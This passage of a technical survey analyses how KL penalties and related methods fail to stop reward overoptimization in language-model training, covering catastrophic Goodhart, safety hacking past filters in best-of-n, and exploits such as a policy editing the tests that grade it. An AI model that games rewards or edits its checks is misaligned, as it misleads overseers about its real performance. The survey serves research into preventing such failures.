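*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same kind of leftover weight to restrain an agent. Most of the time, the agent maximizes reward using a Bayesian model of its environment, rather than imitating anyone. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls too low.

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows for a very bad reward, −L. For any simple event E that hasn't happened yet, the model has to leave some weight w on the possibility that E leads to a reward of −L forever. Once E happens, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·w. The mentor takes over if the expected value is −1 or lower. If w is 2^−20, about one in a million, L has to be at least about 2.1 million for the bound to reach −1.

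In Theorem 1, the weight on programs that change their behavior after a new event lets the agent maximize reward. Here, the agent gives up control because it puts weight on environments that change after a new event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for large enough L, the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. If the mentors' policies have short descriptions, it also never takes an action to which all the mentors would give probability zero. This is the same protection the pessimistic imitator offers, but without a KL penalty.

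The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can achieve. It eventually performs at least about as well as the best mentor at almost every step. The number of extra handovers for safety is finite, but its proven upper bound grows in proportion to L. With L at 2.1 million, a discount factor of 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 145 billion steps.

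This method isn't computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They cite recent evidence that neural networks have a bias toward simple explanations, which would make both the theory and practical approximations more relevant. The agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it also avoids achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and its mentors might be unable to stop that successor.

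## What happens when the reward is badly wrong on rare outputs?

The effect depends on how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference model. If they become rare slowly enough, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility. If they become rare quickly and the reward model's errors are unrelated to true utility, the KL penalty works well. The reward models tested so far mostly seem to avoid the first problem, but their errors are related to true utility, and enough optimization still makes outputs worse.

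### Measuring overoptimization

The best-known measurements, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used models much weaker than today's. Tracking true utility throughout optimization would have taken too many human judgments, so the researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

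As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the change in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, describe the initial improvement and the later decline. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

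Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold scores of policies optimized against them fell less. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty because they found that adding one widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a KL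 divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization raises the gold score by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

In that case, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal on outputs unlike its training data.

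Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the reward model helps. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by b·d·ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers didn't test.

The gold model is correct by definition in these experiments, so they leave out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

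### Later replications

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments of the outputs in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

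In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the measurements with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Besides best-of-n, they applied the exponential reweighting of π* directly to the sampled answers. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly as √(ln M) with both methods.

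They also derived an upper limit on the gain for any policy with a KL budget of K nats:

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits the gain from optimization. The second limits the gain from data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant one. If p were 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the data limit by only 37%. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

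The derivation assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, so comparing some answers gives no information about others. Real reward models do generalize, but the formula still explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak scores. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fit almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, so their experiment tests how well the reward models guide selection, but not what happens when they are used in reinforcement learning.

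### Unlimited reward with almost no divergence

The KL term in this limit depends on rewards being normally distributed, which makes extreme scores very rare. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when such scores are more common, writing the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, the probability of a score above x, multiplied by e^(ax), grows without limit as x increases. Under this definition, normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

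Their first theorem is that if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs one, taking the reference's average reward to be zero:

1. Choose a high score t. Let p_t be the probability that the reference writes an output scoring above t.
2. Raise the total probability of these outputs to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and lower the probability of all others. Keep the reference's proportions within each group.
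3. The outputs above t score more than t, and the others average zero or less. The average reward therefore rises by at least (c/t − p_t)·t, or c − t·p_t. Because the reference's average is finite, t·p_t tends to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least about c.
4. The proportions within each group haven't changed, so the KL divergence is that of two coins with probabilities c/t and p_t. This is at most (c/t)·ln(1/p_t).
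5. A heavy tail means that for any a > 0, p_t is eventually larger than e^(−at), so ln(1/p_t) is less than at. The divergence is then less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence tends to zero.

The table compares a heavy tail and a light tail for c = 10. An output from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. The average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light tail.

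| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the rewards were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the divergence would increase with t and would be about 500 nats at t = 100.

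Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the policy chooses one token at a time. They also prove that if true utility is light-tailed, average utility approaches the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. A policy can therefore earn enormous reward while being no more useful than before training, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

In this result, the policy's average utility is no worse than the reference's, so the catastrophe is that training achieves nothing. But the first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the harm done by the reference's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can have arbitrarily high expected harm.

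### No reweighted optimum

The formula for π* also fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because Z is infinite. Outputs that score above t contribute at least p_t·e^(t/β) to Z, and by the definition of a heavy tail, this bound grows without limit as t increases. This is true for every β, so a stronger penalty doesn't make Z finite.

No other policy is optimal either, because the objective has no maximum. The policies in the proof score about c − β·KL, where c can be as large as we like and the KL divergence tends to zero. A cap on KL divergence has the same problem, because the average reward has no upper limit under any positive cap.

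### When the penalty works

The outcome is very different if the error is independent of true utility and both have light enough tails. Writing V for utility and X for the error, the weight in the formula splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

V and X are independent under the reference, so they remain independent after reweighting. V therefore has the same distribution as if the reward had been the true utility. For a given β, the error does not reduce utility and only increases the KL divergence.

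For example, suppose V and X are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the proxy reward by 4 and true utility by 2, with a divergence of 4 nats. Half of that divergence comes from favoring outputs with high errors. With a perfect reward, the same gain in utility would need only 2 nats.

If utility has no upper limit, it keeps growing as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed distributions, but the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition. With the exponential tail from the table, Z is infinite once β is 1 or lower. Z is finite at every β only if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as in a normal distribution.

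The error's tail also matters for other kinds of optimization. Suppose a designer accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average utility of the accepted outputs falls back to the reference model's average. Almost every accepted output passes because of a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough, passing usually requires high utility too, and average utility grows without limit.

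### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic test because a language model's ordinary outputs resemble those of a reference model. The rewards for these texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random tokens was ambiguous.

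Samples of this size reveal little about outputs rarer than about one in 16,000, and a policy with a divergence of 10 nats could produce some of these every time. The researchers' search for high-scoring strings, described earlier, covered much rarer outputs, but even the best string it found scored far too low to justify its divergence of 1,340 nats. A stronger search might still find worse cases.

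Strictly speaking, no language-model reward is heavy-tailed, because a limited context length allows only finitely many outputs. Some output therefore has the highest reward, and Z is finite. But a large enough maximum has almost the same effect as no maximum. Suppose the designers clip the rewards in the heavy-tailed example at 10,000. The reference reaches that score once in a trillion outputs, so a policy can reach it every time with a divergence of 27.6 nats. At β = 1, the reward then exceeds the penalty by more than 9,900. Clipping at 5 would be much safer, because rewards would range from 1 to 5 and no output could become more than e^4, or about 55, times as likely.

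Policies with almost no divergence are only one way to get a high reward. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to drive up both reward and divergence, and true utility might then rise too. They expect worse results with a KL cap, or with a penalty that developers adjust to reach a target divergence. Under a cap, a policy can give up improvements in ordinary answers and use the freed KL budget to produce more extreme errors. This trade raises the average reward once the rewards for errors are large.

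### Errors that depend on utility

If the tested reward models are light-tailed, the theorem for independent errors predicts that utility keeps rising, but Gao and colleagues found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility aren't independent, perhaps because the features that produce overestimated scores also make answers worse. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

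They give an example to show that it isn't enough for the reward model to be right on average. Suppose utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. For outputs with utility between −1 and 1, the reward model's error is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. For all other outputs, it makes no error. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of utility.

Now accept only outputs with a proxy reward of at least 6. An output with a true utility of 6 or more is about a billion-to-one event. An ordinary output with a large error is over a million times as likely to pass, so the average utility of accepted outputs is only about 0.4. Raising the threshold further never brings the average above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among ordinary outputs those with higher utility need a smaller error to pass.)

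Clipping the reward can also create new errors. Kwa and colleagues discuss a stock-trading agent whose reward should depend on profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an unclipped reward exposes training to catastrophic Goodhart if the measured profit is wrong. But if the designers clip the reward at its value for a $1 million loss, the agent gets the same reward for losing $1 billion as for losing $1 million. Clipping works better when extreme scores are mostly mistakes than when they reflect outcomes that matter.

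### Limited data and chi-squared penalties

A reward model can be badly wrong on rare outputs because it was trained on few of them. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty is too weak to account for the resulting uncertainty.

Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 over the reference's outputs. Its reward for an output with a probability of one in a million can still be too high by 10, because the average weights each squared error by the output's probability. If a policy writes this output 10% of the time and otherwise matches the reference, it gains an average of 1 point of undeserved reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.06 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.11.

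The chi-squared divergence accounts for this possibility. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most

(root-mean-square error under the reference) × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. In the example, χ² is about 10,000, so the limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1, exactly the undeserved reward. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't gain much from errors in a reward model that is accurate on typical outputs.

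Huang, Zhan and colleagues use this idea in a method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO by replacing the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. They keep the KL term because DPO's derivation needs positive probabilities, and a chi-squared penalty alone can make an output's optimal probability exactly zero even when its probability under the reference model is positive.

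Define an output's ratio as its probability under the optimal policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The ratio plus its logarithm can differ between two outputs by at most R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. At least one output has a ratio of 1 or less, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. If R/β = 10, this limit is 11, while the limit under a KL penalty alone is about 22,000.

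In the earlier four-output example, the exploit had a probability of 0.01% under the reference model and a reward of 3, while the good answer had a reward of 1. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces the exploit.

| β | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 0.97% |

With the combined penalty at β = 0.2, the good answer has a probability of 99.7%, compared with 29% under the KL penalty. The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer only when β falls to about 0.0004, rather than 0.22 under the KL penalty.

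This also changes how much data the theory requires. The guarantees for earlier methods such as DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could produce, including policies that concentrate on outputs nobody labeled. For χPO, the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. The measure of coverage is 1 + χ², where lower is better. It is 10 for a policy that writes only the best tenth of the reference's outputs, and a billion for one that always writes a one-in-a-billion output.

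The guarantee has practical limits. It requires a network that can represent the optimal policy, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. The best β also depends on quantities that developers don't know, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. The guarantee concerns the reward that explains the labelers' preferences, so it doesn't help when those preferences are mistaken.

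A chi-squared limit can also prevent catastrophic Goodhart for some heavy-tailed rewards. By the same inequality, the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the example with tail 1/t³, the standard deviation is 0.87, so with a chi-squared divergence of 1 the average reward can rise by at most 0.87. The protection disappears if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

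Developers can also try to correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that trains a policy on a flawed reward, asks people to compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, and uses their answers to correct the reward, mainly by lowering scores that were too high. In simulated control tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but the researchers didn't test it on language models.

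### Safety hacking in best-of-n sampling

Another option is to reject unsafe outputs with a separate safety model before the reward model ranks the rest. A perfect filter would give every unsafe output zero probability, so the support result would apply. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the filter makes mistakes. They use "safety hacking" to mean choosing an unsafe output that passes the filter.

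If unsafe outputs that pass the filter tend to get the highest reward scores, best-of-n will select them once n is large enough. For example, suppose one output in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above every safe output. Best-of-256 picks such an output 23% of the time, and best-of-3,000 does so 95% of the time. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of such safety hacking can approach 1 as n grows, even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

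Safety hacking doesn't require heavy tails in the technical sense. In a simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. Reward scores were normally distributed in both groups that passed, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 for unsafe ones. A score of 2 is six standard deviations above the mean for a safe output but only 1.8 for an unsafe one, so almost every output that scores above 2 is unsafe. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

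The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each of 714 harmful prompts 256 times, filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. A separate model judged which answers were unsafe. When at least one answer passed the filter, the selected answer was unsafe 9.1% of the time with one sample per prompt and 13.4% with 256.

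The 13.4% includes 1.6% of cases in which only unsafe answers had passed and 11.7% in which a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, the overall rate at 256 samples fell to 6.8%, below the rate with a single sample. The filter and the answers were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the answers.

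The researchers also tried a chi-squared penalty that limits how far selection can move from the distribution of answers that pass the filter. For a fixed penalty and a bounded reward, this limits safety hacking no matter how many samples developers draw. The penalty kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to its starting level with Beaver, but with Skywork it led to a higher rate than ordinary best-of-n, 8.7% against 6.8%. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and the penalty limited that improvement too.

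## Do trained models stay within what the formula allows?

Training can miss the optimum in two directions. It starts at the reference model and uses a limited number of steps and samples, so it can leave rare outputs rare even where the formula would make them common. It can also push probabilities past the formula's limits, because each update changes weights that the model uses for all its outputs.

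### Outputs that training never samples

Limited sampling leaves rare harms in place, and it also keeps training from reinforcing rare outputs with high rewards. If the reference model produces an output once in a billion samples and training draws a million samples for that prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 0.1%. At R/β = 20, the optimal policy could produce this output a third of the time, but a training run that never samples it gets no reward signal from it.

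Even an exact gradient wouldn't help much. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses among a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. The log-odds of outcome i against outcome j then change at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose an ordinary answer has probability 50% and advantage 0.1, while an exploit has probability one in a billion and advantage 3. The answer's term is 0.05, about 17 million times the exploit's. A KL penalty changes the advantages but keeps the factor p. The formula for π* describes where the odds finally settle, and a real run may stop long before a rare exploit gets there.

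GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, their rewards all equal the average, and the prompt gives no reward signal. With groups of 16, this happens 98% of the time on a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts.

These limits protect less when the same trick works on many prompts. For example, a policy that can edit the tests that grade its programs might happen to do so in any coding task. Once one such edit earns the reward, the update can make editing the tests more likely in every coding task.

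### How shared weights raise them anyway

Training can also raise the probability of an output that it has never sampled. Suppose an output requires nine consecutive steps, each with probability 10%, for a total probability of one in a billion. If training on other prompts raises each step to 90%, the total rises to 39%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, suggest that something like this may explain new successes on puzzles such as graph coloring, where a model often gets single steps right but rarely all of them. They didn't test this hypothesis separately.

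*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) works out when this can happen in a simplified model. The policy already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step, and a checker scores only the final answer. Training reinforces a choice if its "task-advantage ratio" is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. This ratio is the probability of success after making the choice divided by the probability of success without it.

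Training finds the whole chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length if each correct step makes success more likely by a clear enough margin, but it can take exponentially long if partly correct chains are no better than wrong ones. If the starting model is weak, training can even discourage correct steps. Suppose the correct first step leads to the right answer only 1% of the time, because the model usually gets the later steps wrong, while a crude guess is right 5% of the time. The ratio of the correct step's success rate to the guess's is then 0.2, so training makes the correct step less likely.

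The same rule applies to bad behavior. Training can reinforce the first step toward an exploit well before any sample contains all of it, if that step alone slightly raises the reward. Barzilai and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which would slow such changes.

### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Some training code optimizes a different objective from the one its designers intended. Shah and colleagues traced this to how the code estimates the KL divergence and where it applies the estimate.

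Two common estimators of the KL divergence, K1 and K3, use one sampled token at a time. K1 is the log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), and K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. For the even split in the earlier two-output example, K1 is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, and K3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Both average 0.51 nats, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and tends to vary less.

Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which training differentiates. Each option captures only one part of the true gradient of the KL penalty. Putting the estimate in the reward captures the change in which outputs the policy samples, and putting it in the loss captures the change in the estimate for each output. For K1 the second part averages zero, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty on average.

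| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |

The K3 estimator of KL divergence, when used as a penalty in the reward, wrongly penalizes underused tokens more than overused ones. A token that the policy uses a tenth as often as the reference model has a K3 of 6.7, while one that it uses ten times as often has a K3 of 1.4. Training therefore tends to make underused tokens even rarer.

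K3 in the loss matters most for safety because GRPO uses it. Its gradient is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, which barely restrains outputs that the reference almost never produces. To see the difference, we can treat each output in the earlier four-output example as a single token. We can leave out the fourth output because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference would never sample it. The table shows how often the exploit, which has a reference probability of 0.01%, appears after training converges.

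| β | Intended penalty | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.59% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 90% |

At β = 1, the intended penalty keeps the exploit below one in 1,000 outputs, but with K3 in the loss, the exploit becomes the most common output. A run might still stop before that point, for the reasons above. Even then, a developer who calculates a safety bound from β would be using a formula for a different objective.

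Shah and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy, but not on safety. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%.

Many large systems also generate samples with a policy that is several updates old, and in that case none of the four options gives an exact gradient. With β = 0.005, the two stable options still prevented instability that appeared in runs with no penalty.

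### Weak penalties and missing ones

In many recent recipes, the KL penalty is too weak for the ratio bound to matter. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026), DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty. Microsoft AI also trained MAI-Thinking-1 without one.

For rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.001 allows an output's probability to rise by a factor of e^1000, or about 10^434. At that β, the 133-token string that Kwa and colleagues found, which has a surprisal of 1,340 nats, would incur a penalty of only 1.34 points.

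The stated β can also overstate the penalty. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. On a prompt the policy solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so this doubles the reward relative to the penalty. On a prompt it solves 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the reward counts for about ten times as much. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward on hard prompts, where a rare cheat can raise the reward the most.

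Without a KL penalty, the remaining limits are the learning rate, the number of updates and clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. These limit how fast the model moves away from the reference model rather than how far it can go. If clipping held each increase to 20%, a token's probability could still rise from one in a billion to 10% in about 100 updates.

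Huang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent performance from declining during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference, with several values of β. At β = 0.1 and below, the score eventually fell. At β = 1, it neither fell nor improved.

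The reward in this experiment checked the final answer, as the test did, so a flawed proxy doesn't explain the decline. Huang and colleagues attribute it to solution patterns that earn reward on the training problems but don't carry over to new ones. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but did much less to reduce KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when a policy gives very low probability to outputs that the reference produces. They got better results by adding a correct answer from the reference to each group of samples, as part of a method that has no KL penalty.

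### Resetting the reference

Developers sometimes replace the reference with the latest policy during training. ProRL, a recipe from Nvidia for long reinforcement-learning runs, does this periodically, and ARMOR includes it as an option. If each round reaches its optimum, the exponential factors multiply, as in the earlier example of repeated training. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

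where π_ref is the original reference. The table follows the four-output example through five rounds at β = 1.

| Round | Exploit | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.59% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.26 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.47 | 5.96 |

A developer who monitored only the divergence from the latest reference would never see it exceed half a nat, even as the exploit became the most common output. Resetting the reference before a round has converged slows the exploit's growth but does not cap it.

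### A narrow optimum

Trained models often produce less varied outputs than their references. This may be partly because training fails to reach π*, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that π* itself is often concentrated on a few outputs.

By the odds rule, if two correct proofs have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between them. If that ratio is 100 to 1, the second proof would need an extra reward of β·ln 100 to become as common as the first, which is 0.046 at β = 0.01. Each proof gets at least 10% of their combined probability only if the extra reward is between about 0.024 and 0.068. So at a small β, the optimal policy rarely gives both proofs a substantial share.

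Training without a penalty can narrow the policy further. Suppose a policy uses one correct method 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods have an advantage of 0.6, but their terms in the equation from Sinha and colleagues are 0.18 and 0.06, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. The formula for π* would have kept that ratio at three to one.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward. Their equation only partly supports this. If every outcome earns exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the odds don't change. The drift also slows as failures disappear.

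One proposed solution divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In a grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the corrected version covered all four.

This correction could make a reward error more dangerous, because it also cancels the reference model's influence. In the four-output example, the exploit's reward is three times the good answer's. Without a KL penalty, making probabilities proportional to reward would give the exploit a 75% probability, however rare it was at the start, though training would still have to sample it first.

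### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models solutions they almost never found before. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. According to Barzilai and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR often improved pass@k only for small k, and that base models often did better for large k. Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed ProRL, reply that this happens in specialized domains where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand a model's reasoning elsewhere.

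Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on the same questions, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question for most mathematics tests, 1,024 or 2,048 for most other tests, and 256 for OLMo-2.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
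| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR 7B (text and images) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Random variation between samples would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it can't explain an imbalance like 175 to 48, but it could easily explain the imbalances in the last three rows. The starting models had already had some fine-tuning, so none was strictly a base model.

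The losses clearly depart from the formula. With a 0-or-1 reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then can't fall for any k. Their theorem applies to a fixed reference and to prompts on which training reached the optimum. The tests used new questions, and ProRL also reset its reference. Still, a developer who used the formula to predict the model's behavior on new questions would have been wrong.

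Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random 8,192 times would have a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once. RLVR makes final answers less varied, so the trained model is less likely to hit the right one by luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can distort results when a model gets many attempts.

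They also trained two copies of a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems, one with DAPO and the other by imitating worked solutions. On the Minerva mathematics test, the DAPO copy scored higher with one attempt, 41% against 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained copy solved 67% of the questions, the base model 63% and the DAPO copy 55%. Worked solutions can teach a model things that it would rarely write, whereas DAPO trains it only on its own samples.

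The number of questions a model stops solving can grow as training continues. In a run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, pass@256 on an olympiad test fell from 88% to 80% over 300 steps. At step 30 the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61.

On some puzzles, though, ProRL kept its lead over its starting model at the largest budget tested. On the boxnet task, it solved 49% of questions within 16,384 attempts, while the starting model solved 35%. Both sides of the dispute therefore have supporting evidence, and which model solves more questions depends on the task as well as on k.

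The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem. On a graph-coloring puzzle with 20 vertices, the starting model solved 0.1% of questions within four attempts and 90% within 4,096. After ProRL training, it solved 88% on the first attempt. Training may only have made existing solutions more reliable, but if the solution were a harmful act, a change from almost never to almost always would be as serious as learning a new ability.

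### What thousands of failures can show

Thousands of failed samples don't show that the chance of success is zero, just as 10,000 harmless samples didn't rule out harm in the earlier safety tests. After 8,192 failures, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.037% (at 95% confidence), and training on reward could raise it a lot. A solution that appears only after training may therefore be fully consistent with reweighting the reference model.

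Testing a model with only a few attempts per problem can understate what it can solve. On a set of dice problems, ProRL's starting model solved none within four attempts, 2% within eight, 54% within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192.

Sampling settings can also hide solutions, no matter how many samples are drawn. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p truncation at 0.95. If a solution requires a token with probability 1% where another token has 99%, truncation removes the 1% token every time. The model would then never produce that solution, even though it could without truncation.

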